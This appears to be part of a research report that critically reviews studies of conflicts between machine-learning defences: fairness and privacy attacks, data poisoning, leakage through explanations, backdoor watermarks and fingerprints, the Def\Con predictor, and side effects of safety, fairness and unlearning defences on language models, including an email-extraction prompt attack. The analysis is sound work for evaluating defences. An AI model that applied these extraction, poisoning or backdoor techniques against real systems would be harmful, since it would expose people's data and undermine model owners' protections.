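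Equal opportunity added no risk for this subgroup because it constrains predictions only for people whose true label is "yes". The subgroup's true label was "no", so the constraint put no pressure on the model to fit it. Chang and Shokri write that the different measures show similar patterns, but in their own results, whether this subgroup lost privacy depended on the measure. If the worst-served people had been in the "yes" class, equal opportunity could have exposed them too.

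Correcting the outputs after training lowered the attack's accuracy from 63.9% to 55%. But it equalized error rates mostly by making the model worse for majority-group members with the label "no", for whom its accuracy on new records fell from 85% to 48%.

The absolute attack figures are probably too high, because Chang and Shokri approximated the strongest possible attacker by choosing the thresholds that best separated the actual training records from the others. With 25 records on each side, an attack with no information would still average about 58% if its threshold were chosen afterwards in each run. This bias doesn't explain the increase under equalized odds, because it applies to both models.

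Chang and Shokri trained decision trees on three real data sets, two of which they tested once with race and once with sex as the protected attribute. In all five cases, equalized odds raised the attack's accuracy on the subgroup for which the model was least accurate, which need not belong to a minority. The increases ranged from 2 to 11 points. The largest, from 71.1% to 81.8%, was for white law students with the negative label, while the model's accuracy on new records from this subgroup rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Non-white students with the same label lost five points of accuracy and also became slightly easier to identify as training records.

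Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, got a different result with neural networks that classify photos of faces. They trained more than 400 models on data in which one group outnumbered the other nine to one. Existing attacks that infer membership or sensitive attributes were less successful against the fair models, partly because these models were less confident about most of their training images. This is limited reassurance, because Tian and colleagues also found that such attacks work poorly on any classifier with two classes.

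A stronger attack compares a fair model's predictions with those of the biased model it replaced. Fairness training shifts the scores of majority and minority training records differently, and records outside the training data don't show the same shifts. A company that replaces a biased model with a fair one could therefore expose its training data to anyone who saved the old predictions.

### Demographic parity and attribute inference

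Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, considered an adversary who sees only the model's prediction for a person and wants to guess that person's sex or race. The adversary also has a sample of similar people whose sex and race are known. If the prediction is a plain yes or no, the best possible balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\big|\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=1]-\Pr[\hat y=1\mid s=0]\big|\Big)$$

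The proof only has to cover four rules: always guess "man", always guess "woman", guess "man" for flagged people and "woman" for everyone else, or the reverse. The first two score 50%. Against Model A, the third rule is right for 25% of men and 84.5% of women, an average of 54.75%. Against Model B, no rule beats 50%, because the model flags both sexes at the same rate.

Equalized odds gives no such protection. Under that constraint, the gap in prediction rates between men and women equals the gap in their true rates of high earners multiplied by the model's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For Model A, this is 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095. A perfect income model also satisfies equalized odds but would let the adversary reach 59.5%. A more accurate model can therefore reveal more about people's sex while remaining fair by this measure.

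If the adversary sees confidence values, the whole distribution of those values has to match across subgroups to prevent attribute inference, and adversarial debiasing aims for this. On census data, the attack by Aalmoes and colleagues inferred race with 61% balanced accuracy and sex with 68% when the model was not debiased. Debiasing brought both close to 50%. Fairness methods also worked against the attack when the model was trained on Alabama's census data and the adversary's sample came from another state.

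Enforcing demographic parity with exponentiated gradient reduced accuracy by 15% on the census data. If the original model was about as accurate as the other income models in this report, the constrained model was less accurate than answering "no" for everybody. Answering "no" for everybody also satisfies demographic parity and reveals nothing about anyone's sex, so it is easy to get a strong privacy result from a model that is no longer useful.

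One defence can therefore provide both group fairness and attribute privacy, but only if the fairness criterion is demographic parity and the adversary sees nothing but predictions. In their paper on combining defences, Duddu and colleagues claim too broadly that a developer who has one of these properties gets the other "for free".

### Recovering a whole column of sensitive data

Ferry and colleagues gave the adversary much more information. The adversary has all the training data except one column, such as sex, and wants to reconstruct it. They also have the model's predictions on those records and a separate sample that includes everyone's sex. They first train an ordinary classifier to guess each person's sex, with a confidence for each guess. They then make the smallest changes to the guesses, weighted by confidence, that satisfy the fairness constraint.

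Suppose the adversary first guesses that a group of 1,000 people contains 500 men, of whom the model flagged 150, and 500 women, of whom it flagged 100. Those rates are 30% and 20%, so if the model satisfies demographic parity, some of the guesses must be wrong. The adversary can bring both rates to about 25% by relabelling as women the 33 flagged "men" whose sex it is least sure of.

On the Adult records, this correction raised the adversary's accuracy at guessing people's sex from 81.4% to 85.8%. On newer census data from Texas, accuracy at guessing race rose from 71.5% to 76.4%. Equal opportunity added just 0.2 points on Adult, because it gives the adversary information only about the minority of people with high incomes.

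For this attack, the adversary needs to know only which fairness measure the model satisfies and how closely, and can estimate both from the separate sample. With estimates instead of the true constraint, the result on Adult was 85.6%, almost the same. Keeping the constraint secret is therefore a poor defence. Duddu and colleagues discount the attack because they say the adversary has to know the fairness algorithm and its settings, but the demanding assumption is that the adversary has the rest of the training data.

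| Attack | What the adversary has | What the adversary learns | Effect of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A person's record, subgroup and true label, and the model's loss | Whether the record was in the training data | Equalized odds can help the attack |
| Attribute inference from predictions | The prediction, and a sample with known attributes | One person's sex or race | Demographic parity can block the attack |
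| Recovering a column | The rest of the training data, the predictions and a sample with known attributes | Sex or race for everyone in the training data | Knowing or estimating the constraint helps the attack |

These results are compatible. If a bank's decisions satisfy demographic parity, a decision by itself gives no clue to an applicant's sex. But the bank can't guarantee that the sex of people in its training data will stay private, because someone who already has the rest of their records can use the same parity to correct wrong guesses. The bank would also need to test separately, for each subgroup, whether an attacker can tell whose records were in the training data.

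### The 2026 subgroup audit

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference more widely. They used ten versions of six real data sets, including COMPAS, bank marketing, law school and medical spending data, plus Chang and Shokri's synthetic data. They trained decision trees, random forests and neural networks with five fairness methods: three that change the data, one that acts during training (exponentiated gradient), and one that adjusts the outputs. They ran two loss-threshold attacks and a version of LiRA on each subgroup and averaged the results over 20 runs.

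No method lowered the risk in every case. Exponentiated gradient reduced it most for random forests but performed poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Reweighing reduced the risk slightly on these simpler models. Altering attributes to make them less related to the protected group sometimes raised the risk and sometimes lowered it. Adjusting the outputs brought the attacks close to 50%, but moved errors between subgroups unpredictably.

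The fairness method changed overall accuracy by only 1% to 3%, but it changed subgroup accuracy by as much as 33%. An auditor who checked only the overall figure would miss most of its effect. Adding differential privacy reduced the attacks' success to near that of guessing in most subgroups, but some of them lost almost all accuracy.

The smallest subgroups remained the most exposed under every method. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's effect on the model is inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup. Removing one person from a subgroup of 50 then changes the model 20 times as much as removing one from a subgroup of 1,000. The approximation assumes the model learns each subgroup more or less separately.

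Some of the pattern may come from how the attacks were measured. One of the threshold attacks picks the best threshold using the same records it is tested on. This inflates the attack's measured success, most of all in small subgroups, and averaging over 20 runs doesn't remove the bias.

The audit supports Chang and Shokri's warning about small subgroups but not their general claim that fairness reduces privacy. They used exponentiated gradient with decision trees and neural networks, and it also did badly with those models in the audit. Someone using a random forest could reasonably expect a different result.

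### Poisoning and evasion

Fairness constraints also give data poisoning attacks a new target. Most of the attacks in the survey by Duddu and colleagues try to make a fair model discriminate again. Some use the fair model's gradients to design the poisoned data. Others distort the make-up of the training data or strengthen the statistical link between the sensitive attribute and the label.

A fairness constraint can magnify the effect of a small amount of poisoned data. Suppose a developer trains Model A to satisfy equal opportunity, and an attacker adds records of 40 women, about 2% of the data, who resemble low earners but are labeled "over $50,000". The training data now contains 150 women labeled as high earners, of whom the model flags 66, or 44%. To match the 60% rate for men, it has to flag 24 more. The easiest way may be to flag women who resemble the poisoned records. Most of these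 women are low earners, so the constraint would make the model's predictions for women less accurate.

Fairness training makes evasion easier because it can leave training records closer to the decision boundary. When a subgroup has few examples, the model may satisfy the constraint by bending the boundary around individual people. If the distance from someone's record to the boundary falls from 0.08 to 0.04, an attacker who can alter the record by at most 0.05 can now change the prediction. Duddu and colleagues base this finding on a single study, which argues that fair training and robust training work against each other. Tian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fair models were more vulnerable to attack. The effect seems plausible, but its size for an income model is unknown.

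### What explanations give away

Feature attributions, influence-based explanations and counterfactuals, the three kinds described earlier, each give something different away.

Influence-based explanations pose the most obvious privacy problem because they show people's training records to strangers. Someone who submits a neighbour's record and gets it back as an influential example learns that the neighbour was in the training data. An attacker can collect the data piece by piece by submitting many different records. Duddu and colleagues report that this can recover records perfectly, especially when the data include many unusual people and few attributes.

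Counterfactuals help an attacker copy a model because they show where its decision boundary lies. If a counterfactual shows that working 45 hours a week instead of 40 would change the income model's answer, the attacker has located the boundary with one query. With only yes-or-no answers, finding that point to the nearest hour between 0 and 99 could take seven queries. An attacker can also request a counterfactual for the counterfactual, which gives a second record just on the other side of the boundary. Duddu and colleagues cite work in which this produced good copies with fewer queries.

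Some feature attributions report the gradient of the prediction with respect to each attribute. For a logistic regression, that gradient is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*, where *p* is the confidence value and *w* holds the weights. At a confidence of 0.83, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.141, so a reported gradient of 0.0282 for weekly hours means a weight of 0.2. One complete explanation therefore reveals every weight, and the confidence value then gives the constant term. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,485 queries to extract their income model from confidence values, but one query would have been enough with full gradients.

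Attributions can also reveal whether a record was in the training data, because they reflect how far the record lies from the model's decision boundary, and this distance tends to differ between training records and new ones. The risk grows with the size of the model and the number of attributes. Attributions can reveal a person's sex or race too, and the earlier experiment on distribution inference showed that they can reveal the make-up of the training data.

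### Whether explanations belong under fairness

Model A's 9.5-point gap shows that its predictions differ by sex, but not which attribute is responsible. An explanation can help identify that attribute, which is the argument for classifying explanations under fairness.

But explanations can also hide bias. Duddu and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that make a discriminatory model produce innocent-looking explanations. Explanation quality also differs more between subgroups in large models. So even when an explanation shows no weight on sex or marital status, an auditor still has to compare the model's predictions for men and women.

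That comparison needs only the predictions, each person's sex and, for equalized odds, the true labels. Explanations are most useful afterwards, to investigate a gap the auditor has already found. The company can give them to the auditor without releasing them to every user, which avoids most of the leaks above. The leaks are another reason to classify explanations under transparency rather than fairness, since a team that treats them as a fairness defence might publish them without testing what they reveal. Where people have a legal right to an explanation, the company can't keep all explanations private, but it can limit how many each person can request and avoid showing anyone else's training record.

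## Watermarks, fingerprints and the problem of combining defences

A lender that wants its income model to be private, fair and hard to fool has to apply several defences to it, and some of these interfere with each other. Defences against model theft are the clearest example, because they exploit weaknesses that other defences remove.

### A backdoor as proof of ownership

The standard watermark is a backdoor planted by the model's owner. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), the owner chooses a secret list of inputs with wrong labels, called a trigger set, and trains the model to give those labels. The owner of an income model might invent 20 people who couldn't exist and label each one by tossing a coin. An independently trained model would match all 20 labels about one time in a million, so a rival's model that matches them is probably a copy.

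A real copy may miss a few triggers. If a model has *m* classes and the labels of *n* triggers are random, the chance that an independent model makes at most *k* mismatches is

$$V=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}$$

With ten classes, 100 triggers and three mismatches, this is about 10⁻⁹².

A dishonest accuser could search for inputs that someone else's model gets wrong and pass them off as a trigger set. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues use a cryptographic commitment, which hides the triggers from everyone else and stops the owner from swapping them later. Once the owner reveals the triggers in a dispute, a thief can train the model to forget them, so the scheme also lets the owner prove ownership without revealing them. No watermark can stop a thief with enough data and computing power from training a new model from scratch.

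A stolen model file still contains the watermark, but a copy made by extraction may not, because the thief's queries may never resemble the triggers. One remedy is for the owner to answer a small share of all queries wrongly, so that a model trained on the answers learns mistakes the owner chose.

### Fingerprints from evasion and membership inference

Fingerprints rely on weaknesses that a finished model already has. In one kind, based on evasion, the owner looks for altered inputs that fool the model and its copies but not independently trained models. The method in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) perfectly separated retrained copies of a CIFAR-10 model from independent models. But training a copy from scratch with adversarial training removed the fingerprint, because the altered images no longer fooled the copy.

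Another kind uses membership inference. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) observe that a stolen copy of a model carries traces of the owner's training data, however the thief made it. The owner has that data and can measure how far each record lies from the suspect model's decision boundary. Training records tend to lie farther from it than new ones.

The difference can be too small to identify a single record but still be clear across many. If it averages a fifth of a standard deviation, a guess about one record would be right 54% of the time, while a guess based on the average of 1,000 records would be right 99.9% of the time. In a theoretical example by Maini and colleagues, membership inference is right 52.6% of the time, while dataset inference almost never fails. On real image classifiers, the owner could be more than 99% confident after revealing 50 training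 records.

### Which pairs failed

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined proofs of ownership with adversarial training and differential privacy. This narrower study, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, led to the eight-risk list. Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 models on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10). Each watermark had 100 triggers from an unrelated data set, such as traffic signs for CIFAR-10, and the privacy budget for differential privacy was 3.

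They also tested radioactive data, a watermark for data sets. The owner makes tiny changes to some of the training images, 10% of them in this test. A model trained on these images has a lower loss on the marked versions than on the originals, so finding this gap in a model suggests that somebody trained it on the data.

The table shows each measure for one defence alone and then for the pair.

| Pair | Measure | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
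|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, differential privacy | Triggers matched | 97% → 36% | 99% → 30% | 97% → 12% |
| Watermark, adversarial training | Triggers matched | 97% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 97% → 97% |
| | Accuracy under attack | 95% → 88% | 69% → 51% | 82% → 65% |
| Radioactive data, differential privacy | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.091 | 0.191 → 0.110 | 0.202 → 0.190 |
| Radioactive data, adversarial training | Loss difference | 0.284 → 0.001 | 0.191 → 0.000 | 0.202 → 0.003 |
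| | Accuracy under attack | 95% → 95% | 69% → 69% | 82% → 81% |

Dataset inference identified the model with near certainty in every combination (*p* below 10⁻³⁰). Szyller and Asokan declared a conflict if the watermark lost more than 30 points, if accuracy with or without an attack fell by more than 10 points, or if the loss difference dropped below 0.01. Three of the six pairs conflicted: the watermark with either defence, and radioactive data with adversarial training.

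Differential privacy weakens the watermark because each trigger is an outlier that the model has to memorize. Radioactive data held up better because thousands of marked images all push the model in the same direction.

However, the result for digits and clothing depends on the 30-point limit. By the formula above, an independent model would match 36 or more of 100 random labels about three times in a trillion, and 30 or more about once in 40 million. An owner who had set a lower threshold in advance could still prove ownership. The evidence is lost only on CIFAR-10, where an independent model would match 12 or more labels about 30% of the time. The private CIFAR-10 model classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly, against 92% without any defence, so it would have been of little value to a thief.

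The watermark survived adversarial training but the protection against evasion suffered, the opposite of what Szyller and Asokan expected. They suggest that the randomly labelled triggers leave pockets in the model that make harmful alterations easier to find. Radioactive data failed because its marks resemble an evader's alterations, and adversarial training alters every image.

Dataset inference passed every test, but it can wrongly classify an innocent party's model as stolen. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two halves, gave one to the owner and trained an innocent party's model on the other. Dataset inference classified the innocent model as stolen with high confidence (*p* = 10⁻¹²). The method may partly detect the type of data rather than the theft. If so, passing the other tests may not prove much. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows that a thief can also evade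 the method by adversarially training the stolen model, which loses some accuracy but is then classified as independent.

It is less surprising that differential privacy didn't stop dataset inference, because its guarantee weakens as more records are considered together, and dataset inference pools many records.

### Attempts to repair the conflicts

Weakening one defence rarely made the other effective again. Using smaller alterations in adversarial training removed the conflict on clothing images but left the model exposed to larger alterations, and the conflict remained on CIFAR-10.

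Szyller and Asokan then applied the privacy or robustness method only to the ordinary training data and trained the model on its triggers separately. With differential privacy, this restored the watermark to 97% on digits and 99% on clothing, and raised it from 12% to 67% on CIFAR-10. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the triggers, which seems acceptable when they are pictures of traffic signs. Separate training didn't resolve either conflict with adversarial training.

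Conflicts are harder to manage when several companies contribute to one model. A firm might buy radioactive images, use a training service that adds its own watermark, and ask for adversarial training. The data seller would lose its mark and the firm would lose some of its protection against evasion, perhaps without either knowing. Szyller and Asokan advise sellers to state in advance which training methods are incompatible with their products.

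### Four questions for predicting a conflict

Testing every combination takes a lot of work, since 11 defences make 55 pairs and 165 sets of three. In a 2025 paper, Duddu and colleagues propose Def\Con, a quick check of whether defences can be combined. It improves on an older rule that two defences work together if and only if they act at different stages (before, during or after training).

Def\Con puts the defences in the order in which the developer applies them, then asks up to four questions:

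1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. What does the second defence change? If it changes the whole model or every training record, it can undo the first defence, so the pair is in conflict. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing, the pair is aligned, meaning that both defences stay effective.
3. Does the first defence use a risk? If not, the pair is aligned. If so, go to question 4.
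4. Does the second defence reduce that risk, on purpose or as a side effect? If so, the pair is in conflict. If not, it is aligned.

The answers come from a short list of properties. In the table, a global change affects the whole model or all the data, and a local change affects only part of the data or some of the predictions.

| Defence | Stage | Change | Uses a risk | Reduces a risk that others use |
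|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor watermark | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Data watermark | Before | Local | Yes | No |
| Watermark in the training objective | During | Global | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on clean data, against poisoning | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Differential privacy | During | Global | No | Yes |
| Group fairness | During | Global | No | No |
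| Pruning, against poisoning | After | Global | No | Yes |
| Watermark in the predictions | After | Local | No | No |
| Dataset inference | After | None | No | No |
| Explanations | After | None | No | No |

One example is a backdoor watermark followed by adversarial training. The watermark changes the data before training and adversarial training acts during it, so question 3 comes next. The watermark uses a backdoor, which leads to question 4. Duddu and colleagues predict a conflict because they count adversarial training as making backdoors less effective. Szyller and Asokan's experiment confirmed the conflict but not this reason for it, since the backdoor survived and robustness fell.

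Differential privacy can also be combined with a watermark in the predictions, the method that answers some queries wrongly. These two defences also act at different stages, but differential privacy doesn't use a risk, so under question 3 the pair is aligned. Duddu and colleagues found that a thief's copy learned the watermark as well as it did without private training (100% on clothing images, and 79% against 78% on faces). A watermark added after training also uses none of the privacy budget. An owner who needs both privacy and proof of ownership could therefore choose this watermark instead of a backdoor in the training data.

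### How well it predicts

Duddu and colleagues first compared Def\Con with results from earlier studies on eight pairs of defences. They then tested 30 new pairs on two data sets. They used a small two-layer network for the clothing images. For UTKFace, a set of 48-by-48-pixel photographs of faces, they used a larger network that predicted whether each person was under 30. They trained each model five times and counted a pair as a conflict if either defence lost effectiveness on either data set.

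| | Eight known pairs | 30 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Def\Con, balanced accuracy | 90% | 81%, or 86% after tuning |
| Different-stages rule, balanced accuracy | 40% | 36% |

Balanced accuracy here is the average of a method's accuracy on aligned pairs and its accuracy on conflicts. Among the new pairs, Def\Con recognized all 22 aligned pairs and five of the eight conflicts. Adjusting the settings then eliminated one of the three conflicts it had missed, which raised its balanced accuracy to 86%.

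The different-stages rule is a poor baseline. It found none of the conflicts in either test, and answering "aligned" every time would score 50%. The 90% is also generous, because Duddu and colleagues used earlier studies to refine the questions, so the new pairs are a fairer test.

The five conflicts Def\Con found were easy to predict, because each combined a watermark with a defence designed to remove backdoors. The researchers used a white square in the image to create both the poison and the watermark, whether that was a data watermark or an ordinary backdoor watermark. A defence that makes a model ignore the square as an attack will also make it ignore the square as a watermark.

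The mistakes are more informative:

| First defence | Second defence | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | Differential privacy | Conflict | Both stayed effective |
| Group fairness | Dataset inference | Alignment | Dataset inference failed on faces (*p* = 0.68) |
| Data watermark | Watermark in the predictions | Alignment | On faces, the second watermark reached 62% instead of 78% |
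| Adversarial training | Pruning | Alignment | Accuracy under attack fell from 77% to 46% on clothing and from 37% to 0% on faces |

The first row comes from the known pairs and the rest from the new ones. Tuning resolved only the clash between the two watermarks. Duddu and colleagues suspect that pruning removes parameters the model needs to resist evasion, and that fairness training moves the boundary on which dataset inference depends. Private training followed by pruning might fail in a similar way to adversarial training followed by pruning, but neither set of tests included that combination.

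### What the four questions miss

For defences at different stages, Def\Con checks whether the second disables the first, but not the reverse. Conflicts where the first disables the second include group fairness followed by dataset inference, and adversarial training followed by a fingerprint made of altered images. Def\Con would classify the latter pair as aligned because adversarial training doesn't use a risk, but the researchers' own survey lists it as a conflict. They left it out of the eight known pairs, where dataset inference represents fingerprints. Including it would lower the balanced accuracy on known pairs from 90% to about 78%.

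The prediction for one of the known pairs also depends on an inconsistent label. The pair combines private data with fair data, both prepared before training. Duddu and colleagues call these changes local when they score the pair, so they predict that it is aligned, as an earlier study had found. Elsewhere in the paper they call such changes global, which would make the prediction wrong. There are so few known pairs that changing this one label would move the score by ten points.

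Answering question 4 requires a correct list of which defences reduce which risks, including side effects, but the survey behind the eight-risk list, also by Duddu and colleagues, has many gaps and disagreements. For instance, it cites poisons designed to work despite adversarial training. Anyone who relied on that result would answer "no" to question 4 for the backdoor watermark and wrongly predict alignment. Broad names also cause errors. Def\Con was wrong about radioactive data because it treats all data watermarks as backdoors that differential privacy suppresses, but radioactive images stay close to ordinary ones. The list also classes dataset inference as using no risk, although it depends on a weak form of membership inference.

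Def\Con predicts a conflict whenever two defences both act during training, as adversarial training, differential privacy and group fairness do. Many developers will ask about such pairs first, but Duddu and colleagues left all ten of them for future work, so the new tests did not check this prediction. Their survey includes several successful combinations of this kind, but each required a specially designed training method, and Def\Con is meant for existing defences used without modification.

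Def\Con handles three or more defences by checking them in pairs and trying different orders when several act at the same stage. Duddu and colleagues tested five sets of three defences that they expected to work, and concluded that all five did. One set combined adversarial training, explanations and a watermark in the predictions. On clothing images, the model kept its robustness and watermark, but the error in its explanations was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone. Unless that is a misprint, it looks like a conflict by the standard they used for pairs. The clothing results for two other sets are identical to the last decimal place, although one uses fine-tuning and the other pruning, so there may be a copying error. The test also included no set that they expected to fail, so it is little evidence of how well Def\Con detects conflicts among three defences.

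Def\Con also leaves out losses in ordinary accuracy, which Szyller and Asokan had counted. Duddu and colleagues report that every pair they predicted would be effective was also acceptably accurate, but they compare each pair with the less accurate of its two defences. An undefended model classified 80% of the faces correctly, and pruning alone lowered this to 65%. Fairness training followed by pruning therefore counts as acceptable at 67%, although a lender would care about the 13 points lost from the original model.

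The results may not carry over to an income model. When Duddu and colleagues tried census data, they could use only four of their 11 defences, which gave two valid pairs: explanations with adversarial training, and explanations with group fairness. Both were aligned, as predicted. Their watermarks were designed for images, so the census test couldn't cover the conflicts that Def\Con detects best.

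## Defences for large language models, where safety joins the list

A classifier can only return one of its labels, but a large language model can write almost anything, including instructions for a crime. Developers therefore train these models to refuse some requests, and researchers usually count harmful output as a separate risk, under safety. CrossRiskEval, the method behind *One Risk Down, Another Up* (October 2025, since revised), sorts risks into safety, fairness and privacy, with no category for security.

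### Safety beside security, or in place of it

Safety in CrossRiskEval covers harmful content such as hate speech, compliance with requests for illegal help, and needless refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would do perfectly on the illegal requests and as badly as possible on the harmless ones. None of these failures requires an attack. CrossRiskEval doesn't cover poisoning or model theft, so it can't show whether a defence makes a language model easier to backdoor or copy.

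Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. They illustrate the distinction with the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals whether noise has garbled the message. Protecting against an attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key, because the attacker can change the text and compute a new checksum.

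By this rule, seven of the eight risks in Duddu and colleagues' list would fall under security and only discriminatory behaviour under safety. Privacy would no longer be a category. Membership inference would count as a security problem, and a chatbot reciting someone's phone number to an ordinary user would count as a safety problem.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) combines security and safety in one framework. Security means protecting AI systems from threats, and safety means that they behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently. Fairness is therefore part of safety rather than a separate category.

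A jailbreak, which gets around a model's refusals, moves between categories depending on the scheme:

| Scheme | A jailbreak | A biased answer to an ordinary question |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Misuse | Out of scope, because nobody attacked |
| Eight-risk list, as Duddu and colleagues apply it to language models | Evasion, under security | Discriminatory behaviour, under fairness |
| Lin and colleagues | Security | Safety |
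| CrossRiskEval | Safety | Fairness |

Separating the terms by intent helps an organization choose tools and assign responsibility. It is less useful for measuring side effects, because people with different intents can type the same test prompt. CrossRiskEval's categories describe what the model does, which suits its purpose better, but they leave out security, which is a real gap.

### The defences

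Preference training shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Unlearning trains a model to stop producing specific content or to lose specific knowledge. Model editing changes parts of a model that its developer has linked to a problem.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training. For a prompt *x* with a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l, it minimizes

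$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the same probability before this training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. Both ratios start at 1, which makes the loss 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

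The researchers applied six defences to each of three models:

| Defence | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Safety | Makes safe responses more likely than unsafe ones |
| Safe Unlearning | Safety | Trains the model to forget harmful responses |
| Unbias | Fairness | Trains the model to forget stereotypical associations |
| Task vector | Fairness | Reverses a change in parameters linked to bias |
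| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Privacy | Makes unwanted text less likely, without a preferred alternative |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Privacy | Pushes the model's activations on unwanted text toward a random target |

A method can belong to more than one category. RMU is a privacy defence in this table, but the researchers also tested a public model that used RMU as a safety defence. DPO can target harmful responses or gender bias. The category depends more on the training data than on the algorithm.

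The three models were two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 2 billion. To check that the results didn't depend on how they had trained these models, the researchers added 14 defended models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that other developers had released. One of these used differentially private training.

### Nine measures and a test for change

CrossRiskEval gives every model nine scores, and a higher score always means more risk:

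| Category | Measure | What the score records |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse | Share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse |
| Safety | Needless refusal | Share of harmless requests it refuses |
| Safety | Toxicity | Average rating from an automatic toxicity detector |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Error rate in telling stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotypical statements it agrees with |
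| Fairness | Biased questions | Share it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy judgement | Distance from people's views on sensitive situations |
| Privacy | Direct requests | Share of requests for private information it doesn't refuse |
| Privacy | Leakage | Share of email addresses an extraction attack recovers |

The researchers ran each test five times on the original model and five times on the defended one, pairing runs that used the same prompts and random seed. They called a change significant if a two-sided paired t-test gave *p* < 0.05. With *d̄* for the average of the five differences and *s* for their standard deviation, this requires

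$$\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{5}} > 2.776$$

The average difference must exceed about 1.24 standard deviations. Its size is reported as a percentage of the original score, so a rise from 20% to 23% counts as a 15% increase.

The five runs all generate answers from the same trained model, so a significant result shows only that two particular models behave differently. Retraining with the same defence might give a different result. Small changes can also count as significant increases in risk, as when NPO raised the larger Llama model's error rate for bias recognition from 59.0% to 59.9%.

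### What changed

Each defended model has six scores outside the category its defence targets, so the 32 models give 192 comparisons. The researchers left out comparisons where the original score was at most 5% and changed by less than five points.

| | Comparisons kept | Risk rose | Risk fell | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models the researchers trained | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
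| 14 public models | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Overall, 128 of 166 comparisons (77.1%) showed a significant change. If the defences had no side effects, about eight would show one by chance at the 5% significance level.

The counts contain two small errors. One passage gives 73 comparisons for the public models, but 84 minus the 15 excluded leaves 69, the number used elsewhere. According to the published scores, the exclusion rule should also have removed 16 comparisons from the first group, but the researchers removed only 11. Three of the five they kept have an original score of exactly 5.0%, so rounding may explain those. Removing all five would change the overall figure only to 77.0%.

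The finding that most side effects raise risk depends heavily on the public models. Among the 18 models the researchers trained themselves, increases and decreases in risk were almost equally common. None of those 18 lost more than 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge, but the researchers reported no such check for the public models. Some of the public models may simply have become worse overall.

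The clearest pattern was that fairness defences raised privacy risk. In the controlled tests, they raised it in 14 of 17 comparisons and lowered it in two. Privacy risk also rose on all 12 scores for the four public models with fairness defences. Privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness risk, raising it in five of 15 comparisons and lowering it in six.

Of the 14 increases, only four were in leakage, with five in privacy judgement and five in direct requests. Their sizes varied widely. The task vector raised the share of direct requests that the larger Llama model failed to refuse from 46% to 78%, while Unbias raised it from 5.0% to 5.4% on the smaller one. The count is good evidence that privacy risk tends to rise, but it is a poor guide to how much private information a defended model would reveal.

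The same defence could also have opposite effects on different models:

| Defence and measure | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, privacy judgement | +28% | −9% | −3% |
| NPO, bias agreement | −23% | +5% | +13% |
| NPO, misuse | +35% | −12% | −16% |
| RMU, misuse | −8% | +0.5% | +1% |

NPO and RMU both target privacy, yet on the smallest model one raised misuse and the other lowered it. Developers therefore have to repeat the tests whenever they change the base model or the defence.

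### When a direct question misses a leak

One public model was a version of Mistral trained with Safe Unlearning. Both it and the original model refused every direct request for private information, but the defended model leaked more email addresses in an extraction attack. The researchers prompted both models with phrases such as "the email address of [name] is", sometimes after examples of real names and addresses from Enron's emails. The original gave the correct address 33.8% of the time and the defended model 54.1%, a relative increase of 60%.

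An auditor who used only direct requests would have found no change, while one who used only the privacy judgement test would have found an improvement, because that score fell by 27%. The three measures cover different abilities, and a model can correctly identify when information should stay secret and still reveal it.

Some of the leakage measured by the extraction test may be guessing instead of memorization. Many company email addresses follow a pattern based on the employee's name, and a model that sees a few examples could work out the rest. An attacker gets a working address either way, but a correct guess doesn't show that the model had kept somebody's data.

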